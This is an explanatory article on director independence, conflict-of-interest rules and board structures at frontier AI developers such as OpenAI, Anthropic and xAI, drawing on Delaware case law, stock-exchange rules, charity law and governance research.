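# Director independence and conflict-of-interest rules at frontier AI developers

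## What directors owe, and who sits above the frontier AI companies

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A board of directors oversees each company, appoints its chief executive, and approves its largest deals, and the directors are legally responsible for how they carry out that oversight. Director independence rules define who counts as an outsider on the board. Conflict-of-interest rules apply when a director's or executive's private interest could influence a decision they must make in someone else's interest. They cover what that person must disclose, who may approve the deal, and when the person must withdraw. Most of this law developed in ordinary business, long before it was applied to AI. It matters in a new way at AI developers because their boards may have to hold back a lucrative product.

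### The work of a board and the duties of its members

According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), a start-up's board usually hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, share options and budgets, and advises on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. It does not run the company from day to day. Who sits on the board depends largely on who invested. Venture capital firms normally insist on board seats when they invest, and as a group they often hold most of the shareholder votes.

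Directors of American companies owe their company two main duties under the law of the state where it is registered. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay proper attention before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

Suppose a company needs a new building, and one of its directors owns half of a property firm that has one to rent out. The market rent is $10 million a year, but the board agrees to pay $12 million. The company loses $2 million a year, and the director gains $1 million through her half of the property firm. Even if she also owns 1% of the company paying the rent, her share of its loss is only $20,000, so she comes out $980,000 ahead. If she argued for the lease and didn't disclose her stake, she breached her duty of loyalty. Her colleagues, who had nothing to gain, may have failed in their duty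 of care if they never checked what other landlords charge.

Courts treat disloyalty more strictly than carelessness. In Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, judges normally defer to a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and with no personal stake. If directors with a stake pushed the decision through, a court may examine whether the price and the process were fair. A Delaware company's charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Both the court's scrutiny and the directors' liability therefore depend largely on who had a personal interest in a decision and whether the other directors knew.

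The lease is an example of a related-party transaction, meaning a deal between a company and one of its directors, executives, large owners, or their relatives or businesses. Such deals are allowed, and the landlord's building may be the best one on the market. The usual remedy is for the director to disclose her stake and recuse herself, which means withdrawing from the decision because of the conflict. Recusal can cover only the vote, or also the discussion, the negotiation and access to information. Its scope matters a lot when the director is the person who knows the subject best.

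If the director instead owned no part of the property firm but sat on its board, she would gain nothing from the lease, yet she would owe one company the highest rent she could get and the other the lowest. Lawyers call this a conflict of duty, which arises when a person owes loyalty to two organisations whose interests differ, even without private gain. A venture capitalist on a start-up's board is in this position whenever the fund wants to sell and the start-up would do better to wait. Selling shares or giving up a fee does not cure a conflict of duty, so the director has to stay out of the decision or leave one of the posts.

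"Independent" and "disinterested" mean different things, though newspapers often use them interchangeably. An independent director is not an employee or manager and has no relationship judged likely to compromise their judgement, though the exact test varies from rule to rule. A disinterested director has no personal stake in the particular decision being made. The director in the lease example could count as independent, since she has never worked for the company and the rent may be small beside its revenue, and still be an interested party when the board votes on the lease. The chief executive can never be independent, being an employee, but could be disinterested in that vote. A company can therefore truthfully state that nearly all of its directors are independent without establishing that any given decision was free of private interest.

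### Three forms of organisation

The kind of organisation directors serve determines to whom, or to what, they owe these duties. Frontier developers use three kinds, and some developers place one kind above another.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general, not an investor, can sue them if they neglect it. When a nonprofit owns or controls an ordinary business, the nonprofit's directors have no legal duty to make money for the business's investors. OpenAI had this structure from 2019. Mathews (2023) reported in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* that its venture investors had no board seats and were surprised when the board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023.

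A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders, can pay them dividends and can list on a stock exchange. The law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The directors decide how to strike that balance. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over the result if their holdings pass a minimum size, but it gives members of the public no such right. The law therefore lets directors give up profit for the public's sake but does little to force them to. A company can also drop its PBC status. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started as a PBC in Nevada but was no longer one by May 2024, according to Quartz.

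In an ordinary listed company, the directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They may spend money on safety or delay a product if they believe this serves the company in the long run, and courts give them wide room to judge that. They have no separate duty to the public to weigh against profit. Stock exchanges add their own rules, and generally require most directors to be independent. A controlled company, which is a listed company where one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, may skip some of those rules.

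| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Listing, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | The Foundation appoints every Group director | Private, preparing to list |
| Anthropic | PBC | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote for the other three | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| xAI, renamed SpaceXSI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | Elon Musk | SpaceX on Nasdaq, since June 2026 |
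| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary company | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold about half the votes | Alphabet on Nasdaq |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Nasdaq |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | Its shareholders, none with control | Nasdaq |

OpenAI's present structure dates from 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special voting and governance rights and does not depend on the size of the Foundation's shareholding, which was 26% when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's. The Foundation's board consists of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and ten directors whom OpenAI calls independent, most of whom also sit on the Group's board. In June 2026 the company filed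 confidential paperwork for a share offering (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that it expects to be ready for the offering in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

Anthropic is both a PBC and a listed company. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. On other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1%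 of the votes. The shares that give the trust and the founders' company these powers have no economic value. Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Many of its strategic business partners hold non-voting shares, so a partner can own a large stake and have no say in who sits on the board.

xAI has nothing comparable between its owner and its board. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026, and in October Musk announced that it would be renamed SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and holds about 82% now. Under the share structure in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the owners of shares with ten votes each elect a majority of the board, and Musk's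 combined holdings decide the rest. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use the exemptions available to controlled companies. Axios also reported that the filing includes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The two companies compete in AI models, so anyone with an interest in both would have to consider SpaceX as both Anthropic's supplier and its rival.

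Legal form is a weak indicator of who holds power at these companies. Meta and Microsoft are both ordinary listed companies, but Zuckerberg can replace Meta's board, while no single person can replace Microsoft's. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, but their directors answer to quite different bodies.

### Why a private stake weighs more when safety costs money

In most companies, people regard it as healthy for directors to own shares, because a director who gains when the shareholders gain has a reason to work hard for them. That reasoning holds only if the directors owe their duties to the shareholders.

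A hypothetical example shows how shareholders' interests can conflict with the public's. A company worth $100 billion has a new model ready. Delaying it for more safety work would cut the company's value by 5%, or $5 billion. Releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe out the company and do $1 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders would prefer release, because their expected loss is $1 billion, compared with a certain loss of $5 billion from delay. When the damage to other people is included, release has an expected cost of $11 billion, more than twice the cost of delay. A director with $20 million in shares would lose $1 million from delay and an average of $200,000 from release, so her financial interest matches the shareholders' and conflicts with everyone else's.

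Her shares also give her a reason for caution, because an accident could make them worthless, but the most she can lose on them is $20 million, however large the damage. The figures leave out any good the model would do for its users in the meantime, which might justify an early release. A director with no shares could still misjudge all of this, but would have no personal reason to lean towards release.

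In an ordinary company, that $20 million would not create a legal conflict, because the director and the shareholders want the same thing. A PBC's directors must also weigh the public's interests, but Delaware's legislature decided in 2020 that owning shares in a PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board strikes that balance. Any stricter standard has to come from elsewhere, such as a company's charter, a policy like OpenAI's on directors who own a stake, or an agreement with a regulator.

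Boards already hold powers of this kind. The California memorandum, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the state's attorney general, confirmed that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can require OpenAI to halt a model's release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the committee can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also serve on the commercial board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". That is her judgement about people under pressure, and nobody has shown that money swayed an OpenAI director on a safety question. Such pressure could also come from an executive's investments in the developer's suppliers, which Altman has had, as well as from shares in the developer.

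### November 2023

The best-known use of a board's power at a frontier developer came on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities, and that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. The board had six members at the time, according to Fan and Nguyen: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman lost his seat, and Brockman, who did not take part in the meeting, lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company the same day. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of Bret Taylor as chair, the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers,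 and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat at that point. Altman has since rejoined the board, and D'Angelo is the only other current member who was on it at the time of the dismissal.

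## What makes a director independent

OpenAI describes every member of its Foundation's board except Sam Altman as independent. Stock exchanges, Delaware's courts, charity law and California's agreement with OpenAI use different tests of independence, and a director can pass one and fail another.

A hypothetical director who has just joined an AI developer's board illustrates the differences. She is chief executive of a bank and owns 1% of it. The bank has revenue of $10 billion a year and spends $250 million of that on AI services from the developer, whose own revenue is $40 billion. She has been a close friend of the developer's chief executive for thirty years, and their families go on holiday together.

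### The stock exchanges' limits

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq both require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, unless it is a controlled company. Under both exchanges' definitions, the board must conclude that the director has no compromising relationship with the company, and the director must also fall within a set of fixed limits, which lawyers call bright lines. The board cannot waive these limits, and it can, and sometimes should, find that a director who is within all of them is still not independent.

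| | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| What the board must find | "No material relationship with the listed company" | No relationship that "would interfere with the exercise of independent judgment" |
| Employment | Not an employee in the past three years; no close relative who was an executive officer in that time | The same |
| Personal payments | No more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, apart from board fees and some pension income | The same limit, with slightly different exceptions |
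| Business between the company and the director's firm | In each of the last three financial years, no more than $1 million or 2% of the director's firm's revenue, whichever is greater | In the current and each of the past three financial years, no more than $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
| Owning the company's shares | Not a bar in itself | Not a bar in itself |
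| Friendship with executives | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Both exchanges also exclude people with certain links to the company's auditor. They exclude executives of another firm if one of the company's own executives sits on that firm's compensation committee.

Under the NYSE's limit on business dealings, the banker is not independent, whatever the board thinks of her. The limit is 2% of her bank's revenue, or $200 million, and the bank pays the developer $250 million. Nasdaq's limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue. The developer is the recipient, so the limit is $2 billion, and the board may call her independent.

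The NYSE limit is based on how much the business matters to the director's employer. When that employer is the customer, Nasdaq's limit is based on how much the business matters to the seller. A bank can be a minor customer of an AI developer and still be hurt by losing the service or the price it pays, but Nasdaq's limit does not account for that. The frontier developers that have listed all come under Nasdaq's rule. At companies of that size, hardly any customer spends enough to automatically disqualify its chief executive from being an independent director, so the decision rests almost entirely on the board's own judgement.

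The limit on business dealings applies only to a director's current employer. If the banker resigned, the bank's payments would immediately stop counting against her, although the board could still consider her old job.

Neither exchange has a fixed rule about a thirty-year friendship. The NYSE's commentary tells boards to consider commercial, banking, consulting, legal, charitable and family relationships "among others", so boards can consider friendship too, though the commentary doesn't mention it. It also says that owning a lot of shares doesn't disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. That concern is too narrow to cover the conflict that arises when a safety measure costs money. A director with $20 million in shares may owe the chief executive nothing and still have a personal reason to prefer an early release.

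### Delaware's courts and the question of friendship

Delaware judges decide whether particular directors could judge a particular matter fairly, not whether they are independent in general. They usually do so after a shareholder has sued. The issue comes up most often when shareholders want the company to sue one of its own executives. The board decides whether the company sues, so shareholders must normally ask it first. They can skip that step and sue on the company's behalf if they show a reasonable doubt that a majority of the directors could consider the request impartially.

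According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Delaware Courts' Evolving View of Director Independence*, judges traditionally focused on financial ties, and a shareholder who cited a personal relationship had to show much more than friendship. Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, took a wider view. Shareholders accused four Oracle directors of selling shares in January 2001 when they knew the company would miss its forecasts. The chief executive, Larry Ellison, had sold more than $894 million worth. Oracle appointed a special committee of two directors to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Both were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the trades. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and its 1,110-page report advised against suing.

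The two Stanford professors did not depend financially on the people they were investigating. They had tenure, and none of the accused could take their jobs away. But one of the accused was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee members. Another had given or directed millions of dollars to the university, and a research institute there had named its conference centre after him. Ellison had also donated millions, and he was discussing a $170 million scholarship programme with Stanford around the time the two professors joined the board.

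Oracle's committee argued that directors are independent unless an interested person dominates and controls them. Strine replied with the example of two wealthy brothers on the same board, neither of whom needs the other's money. Under the committee's theory, one brother could investigate the other. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, and directors belong to institutions where some acts damage a person's social standing. He found that the committee, which had to prove its own independence, had failed to remove a reasonable doubt about it. He did not find that the professors had been dishonest or had favoured anyone.

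The NYSE treats donations much more leniently. A listed company must disclose large gifts to a charity if one of its independent directors is an executive there, but the gifts do not count towards the limit on business dealings. The two Stanford professors were not university executives, so even the disclosure rule would not have covered them.

Nine months later, the Delaware Supreme Court showed how much the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A shareholder wanted the homeware and media company Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia to sue its founder over her sale of another company's shares. Stewart held over 94% of the votes. Two of the six directors, including Stewart, clearly could not judge the matter impartially, so the shareholder needed to raise doubt about the independence of only one more. She pointed to Darla Moore, who had attended a wedding reception with Stewart and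 appeared in a magazine article about their close friendship. She also pointed to Naomi Seligman, who had contacted a publisher at Stewart's request about an unflattering biography.

Veasey (2004), in *Beam v. Stewart*, rejected both arguments. Directors are presumed independent, and to overcome that presumption a shareholder must plead specific facts suggesting that the director would rather risk her reputation than the relationship. Moving in the same circles, or being described as close friends, is not enough, even when the friend controls the company. The Supreme Court disagreed with the lower court's view that Moore's case was close. Veasey wrote that a judge must ask "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" He also suggested that the shareholder might have found better evidence if she had first used her legal right to inspect the company's records.

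Later decisions narrowed the gap between the two cases. In a 2015 case about the energy company Sanchez, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a friendship of about fifty years could support an inference that a director was not independent. Troutman Pepper's *Boards Should Be Mindful of Relationships in Assessing Director Independence* explains that the court distinguished such friendships from the "thin social-circle friendships" in the Stewart case. The court also told judges to weigh personal and business ties together rather than dismissing each separately.

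In the next important case, a shareholder sued the managers and directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, after a 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people. He had to show that enough directors could not consider the suit impartially, and the lower court found him one short. The outcome depended on whether W. J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, was independent. Rankin had started at the company as an administrative assistant to the chief executive's father, according to Willkie (2019). Woodruff Sawyer adds that he worked there for 28 years and that the local college named a building after him following a large donation from the family that ran Blue Bell. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a man who owed his career to one family might be unable to decide impartially whether to sue one of its members.

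*Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) describes that ruling as unanimous. The ruling dealt with safety as well as independence. Blue Bell made a single product, and food safety was its main compliance risk, yet its board had no system for monitoring it. The court allowed a claim that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by never setting one up. A board with no ties to the family that ran the company could have neglected the listeria risk just as badly if no one reported to it.

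McCormick (2024) ruled in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* after a five-day trial, so she had far more evidence than Veasey. The case concerned a 2018 pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion for Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla. Musk owned only 21.9% of the company, but McCormick found that he controlled it for the purpose of this deal. The chair of the committee that negotiated his pay had known him for 15 years. Another member had done business with him for more than 20 years and regularly went on holiday with his family. Tesla's top lawyer, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

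The directors' conduct mattered as much as their history. The board and its pay committee met ten times over nine months to discuss the plan, but they worked from the terms Musk had proposed until he lowered his request himself. "We were not on different sides of things," the committee's chair testified. McCormick said this came close to admitting a controlled mindset. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Compensation Award* (2024) explains that directors who think this way may lack independence even if their ties to the controlling person would not disqualify them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Case Lays Blueprint for Companies to Safeguard Executive Pay* notes that some directors said they wanted a package that would make Musk "happy". McCormick cancelled the plan, but the Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

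Under these cases, the banker's independence depends on what the board is deciding. If it votes on a discount for her bank, she has a stake in the outcome and is not disinterested. If it votes on leasing an office from a stranger, no one has reason to doubt her. If it must decide whether to sue or dismiss her friend, her position is closer to that of the Tesla director who shared holidays with Musk than to Moore's, and the bank's contract gives more reason to doubt her independence. A shareholder would still have to find out about the holidays. At a listed company, the shareholder would also have to overcome the stronger presumption of independence that Delaware in 2025 gave directors who meet the exchange's test.

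A director's vote on delaying a model is harder to classify. Her friend may badly want the release and her bank may want the new model, but she has no personal payment at stake. None of these cases involved such a decision.

### Charity law

Suppose a nonprofit controls the developer, as at OpenAI, and the banker also joins the nonprofit's board. Section 5227 of California's Corporations Code limits "interested persons" to 49% of the directors of a nonprofit public benefit corporation. The term covers anyone the nonprofit has paid for services in the past 12 months, as an employee, a contractor or otherwise, and that person's close relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count.

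The banker is not an interested person under this definition because the nonprofit pays her nothing, even though her bank pays the developer. The rule dates from a time when the main danger was that a charity's directors would put themselves and their relatives on the payroll. It does little about a director whose outside business depends on what the charity controls.

The limit does not bind OpenAI's nonprofit, because it applies to corporations formed under California's nonprofit law and the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general still supervises the charitable assets the foundation holds in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ("the California memorandum") cites the law that extends this supervision to nonprofits from other states. Delaware corporation law sets no minimum number of independent directors for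 a nonprofit, although the directors owe the usual duties of loyalty and care.

Federal tax law applies to the Foundation wherever it is registered. Most large American charities file an annual return called Form 990, which includes the number of independent members on the governing body. A member is not independent if the organisation or a related one employs them, or pays them more than $10,000 a year as a contractor. A member is also not independent if they or a relative took part in a business deal large enough to appear in a separate schedule of the return. Deals with a company can disqualify a member if the member and other insiders own more than 35% of it.

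If the banker owned 1% of the bank, the charity would probably count her as independent on the form. If she owned half of it, the same contract could make her non-independent, even though her friendship and job would be the same. The form also sets no minimum number of independent directors. A charity with none would have to report zero, but that alone would not break the tax rules.

### Paragraph 15 of the California memorandum

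Paragraph 15 of the memorandum contains the test that applies most directly to OpenAI. It requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or members of management, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", "in the determination of the PBC Board". The PBC is OpenAI Group, so its own directors decide which of them are independent.

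The wording is in some ways stricter than the exchanges'. Nasdaq excludes relationships that *would* interfere with a director's judgement, while paragraph 15 excludes any that *could* compromise it. Paragraph 15 also covers interests, so a board could treat a large shareholding as disqualifying. But it has no fixed tests, such as a payment limit, a rule about relatives or a look-back period, so an executive who left last month could qualify if the board agreed. A board that read "could" literally would exclude the banker, while a more lenient board could decide that a thirty-year friendship and a $250 million contract were not disqualifying.

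| Test | Who applies it | Is the banker independent? |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE | The board, within fixed limits | No; her bank pays $250 million and the limit is $200 million |
| Nasdaq | The board, within fixed limits | Yes, if the board finds that her ties would not interfere |
| Delaware courts | A judge, for one decision at a time | Doubtful in a claim against her friend; probably yes in matters that touch neither him nor her bank |
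| California's 49% limit | The charity, under a definition in statute | She is not an "interested person" |
| Form 990 | The charity, under a federal definition | Probably yes, because she owns only 1% of the bank |
| Paragraph 15 | OpenAI Group's board | Either answer is possible |

Whether a director counts as independent affects committee membership as well as the board's majority. Under paragraph 16, OpenAI Group must set up committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, and only independent directors may sit on them. A generous reading of independence would therefore let a conflicted director help set the chief executive's pay or choose new directors.

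Paragraph 15 also covers only the company. The memorandum has no matching requirement for the Foundation's board, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, so the requirement affects them indirectly, but only in their role at the company. The requirement would still apply if OpenAI Group listed its shares as a controlled company, even though the group could then opt out of the exchange's rule that a majority of directors be independent.

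### Whether independent boards oversee better

There is only weak evidence that independence in this formal sense makes companies better run. If it did, having a definition might matter more than how vague it is. Bhagat and Black, in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), studied more than 900 large American companies. They scored each board by its share of independent directors minus its share of insiders, and compared the scores with profitability, market value and share returns over about a decade. Companies with more independent boards did no better. Companies that were doing badly tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no sign that this helped.

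That tendency makes simple comparisons hard to interpret. If struggling companies appoint more outsiders, outsiders will look ineffective even if they do some good. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids this problem by examining outsiders whom companies were required to add. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress and the exchanges tightened their requirements for outside directors in the early 2000s, which forced some companies to change their boards while others already complied.

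On average, the added outsiders made little difference, but their effect depended on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company. More outsiders improved performance where this was easy and worsened it where it was hard. The study measured the difficulty by how many financial analysts followed a company, how much they disagreed and how wrong their forecasts were. This is probably the most relevant finding for AI developers, whose directors must judge unreleased systems that even their builders don't fully understand. A director with no ties to the company may rely more than other directors on what management chooses to tell her.

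Other research suggests that the formal definitions leave out ties that matter. Hwang and Kim's *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009) examined the boards of America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005 for social ties between directors and the chief executive, such as a shared university, military service, home region or industry. By the usual financial and family tests, 87% of the boards were independent. Counting social ties as well reduced the figure to 62%. The boards that met both standards paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

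The study supports Strine's view of human nature over a purely financial test, but it shows only a correlation, and companies that appoint strangers may be stricter in other ways. Its measure is also crude, because two people can attend the same university and dislike each other. Under Veasey's standard in the Stewart case, most of the ties that Hwang and Kim counted would be far too weak to matter in court.

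*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) uses a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Such directors may feel loyal to the person who helped bring them in. As their share rose, chief executives' pay went up, and they became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive predicted close oversight better than the share of all independent directors did. Of Altman's fellow directors at OpenAI, only Adam D'Angelo joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. The measure fits OpenAI imperfectly, though, since some members of the board that dismissed Altman had also joined under him.

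Some newer results are more favourable to formal independence. *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) used the same changes in the exchanges' rules and found that the dismissal of chief executives came to depend more on performance at companies that had to make their boards or nominating committees more independent. *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron, Post and Ward, 2019) pooled more than a hundred studies from over 20 countries and found somewhat less misconduct at companies with more independent boards. Independence may thus do more to police executives than to help the business as a whole succeed.

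None of this research measures how well a board protects the public from a dangerous product. Most of the studies measure profits, share prices, pay or dismissals, which all reflect shareholders' interests. An outside director who persuaded a developer to give up $5 billion by delaying an unsafe model would appear in such data to have hurt performance. The misconduct research comes closer, but it covers only detected violations of existing rules. Serious AI accidents may be too rare to compare statistically, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

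The evidence tentatively suggests that social ties to the chief executive deserve as much attention as contracts, and that an independent director without good information may be of little use. The exchanges' bright-line tests don't cover social ties or the quality of a director's information.

### Who decides who is independent

Critics object to paragraph 15 because it makes the directors judges of one another. The newsletter Obsolete raised this objection on the day of OpenAI's restructuring, arguing that four of the company's eight directors plausibly failed the test: Altman, as an employee, and three whose outside businesses bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. If the board counted those three as independent, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had apparently accepted its judgement. Directors have reason to be lenient with one another, because one who questions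 a colleague's ties invites questions about her own, and a finding against the colleague may cost him his committee seat.

The usual reply is that someone has to judge, and that the board knows the facts best. The NYSE justifies its own rule on the grounds that no list can anticipate every circumstance that might signal a conflict. A rigid list would also exclude useful people. For instance, so many companies now buy AI services that a ban on all customers would rule out many executives who understand the technology. Boards at nearly all listed American companies make the same determination every year, and a court can review it if a shareholder sues.

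That reply is stronger for listed companies than for OpenAI. Listed companies' boards work within fixed limits set by the exchanges, and federal rules require the companies to name the directors they consider independent and describe the kinds of relationship the board weighed. The process still fails at times. Tesla told its shareholders before they voted on Musk's pay that key directors were independent of him, and McCormick found nearly six years later that this was inaccurate. Oracle's committee left many of its Stanford ties out of its enormous report, and they emerged only because the lawsuit forced the parties to exchange evidence. In both cases, an outsider with access to the facts corrected the record.

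Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose September report came from lawyers and policy advocates at two nonprofits, rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 15. It acknowledged that OpenAI complies on a narrow reading, since Altman is the only director who works there, but was concerned that most directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market that could affect their judgement. This does not show a breach, because the memorandum leaves the question to the board. An outsider would need to know how the board read the word "could" to tell whether it applied the standard carelessly.

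The campaign asked OpenAI to state, in the first annual report that the memorandum requires, which directors it considers independent, what standard the board uses, and who sits on the three committees reserved for independent directors. At the time, the campaign could find no public confirmation that these committees existed. Publishing this information would leave the decision about who is independent with the board, but it would let the attorneys general and anyone else compare the standard with the directors the board judged to meet it.

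A more ambitious reform would take the decision about which directors are independent away from the company's board. Giving it to the Foundation's board would change little while most directors sit on both boards. The attorney general or an outside law firm could decide more impartially but would know less about the directors, and a law firm would depend on OpenAI for its fee. Even without reform, if OpenAI Group listed its shares, it would have to identify its independent directors under the same federal rules as other listed companies.

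## OpenAI's rule on directors who own a stake in the company

The stock exchanges do not count share ownership against a director's independence. OpenAI adopted a stricter rule when it first took money from investors, because its directors owed loyalty to a charitable mission, not to shareholders.

OpenAI (2019) published the rule in March 2019, when it announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that could sell stakes to investors and give them to its roughly 100 employees. The partnership capped the returns on those stakes, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Since the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, its directors would decide when investors and employees got paid. OpenAI placed two limits on them:

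- Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time.
- Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision about paying them.

News reports have often described the rule as a complete ban. Mathews, for example, wrote in November 2023 that none of the six people on the board could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. In fact, the rule was written on the assumption that some directors would hold one, and two of those six were co-founders who have since testified to their stakes. Greg Brockman's was worth around $30 billion in May 2026 and Ilya Sutskever's about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The mistake may come from a later statement by OpenAI that its *independent* directors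 held no equity.

The voting rule matters more than the limit on numbers. On a board of eight, three directors with a stake need only two allies to win a vote, so even as a minority they could decide the outcome unless they were barred from voting. But the announcement did not exclude them from the discussion or the negotiations, and it did not specify who would judge whether the rule applied. A board could have read "may conflict" broadly enough to cover the release of a lucrative but risky model, or narrowly enough to cover little besides payouts.

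### Counting the holders

In March 2019 the board had eight members. Three were employees (Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman) and five were outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley). Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, which meant at most three. If all three employees had held stakes, none of the outsiders could have, and the five outsiders would have decided on payouts, with any three of them forming a majority.

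By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six members, which lowered the maximum number of directors who could hold a stake to two. Brockman and Sutskever already held stakes, so Altman could not have taken shares without breaking the limit unless one of them gave up his stake or the board added directors.

These sums depend on what counts as a stake, which the announcement did not define. It listed Hoffman, a venture capitalist, as a director and his charitable foundation as one of the partnership's investors. He had no stake if the term covers only personal profit, since any profit would go to the foundation, but he did if it includes money his foundation had invested. If he also helped to run the foundation, he had a conflict of duty, because it would want a payout that the nonprofit might prefer to withhold. A rule written to keep investors' interests out of the vote should probably have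 excluded him from decisions on payouts, even though he would not profit personally.

Hoffman also sat on the board of Microsoft, which became OpenAI's largest outside investor later in 2019. He had left OpenAI's board by the time Elon Musk sued the company (Fortune, 2025). The announcement did not address directors who served on an investor's board, owned shares in an investor, or were married to an employee with a stake.

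Altman's position raises the same problem. He had no direct stake in the partnership, but he had an interest in a fund that had invested a small amount in OpenAI. The fund was run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to head. The table shows how much depends on whether such indirect interests count. It assumes that Brockman and Sutskever held stakes from the start, which the announcement did not specify.

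| Board | Directors | Most who could hold stakes | Holders, counting only direct stakes | Holders, counting indirect stakes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 | 2 (Brockman, Sutskever) | 4 (also Hoffman and Altman) |
| November 2023 | 6 | 2 | 2 (Brockman, Sutskever) | 3 (also Altman) |

On the broader reading, both boards exceeded the limit. But OpenAI may have counted only direct stakes or ignored small ones, so this doesn't show that it broke its rule. Whether the board complied depended on which definition OpenAI used.

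The voting rule could have applied to the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, because investors had an interest in who ran the company. If the board thought this interest might conflict with the mission, Sutskever should not have voted. D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner would still have outnumbered Altman among the directors without direct stakes. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the board considered if the rule applied.

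### Altman's equity, from 2023 to 2026

By 2023, OpenAI's structure page stated that a majority of the board was independent, that the independent directors held no equity, and that Altman held none directly, his only interest being through Y Combinator. This was stricter for outside directors than the 2019 rule, because they now had to hold no equity for OpenAI to call them independent. But the page described the current situation and did not repeat the voting rule. The partnership had meanwhile become a limited liability company, and OpenAI did not publish its operating agreement, so the public could not check whether the 2019 limits were still in force.

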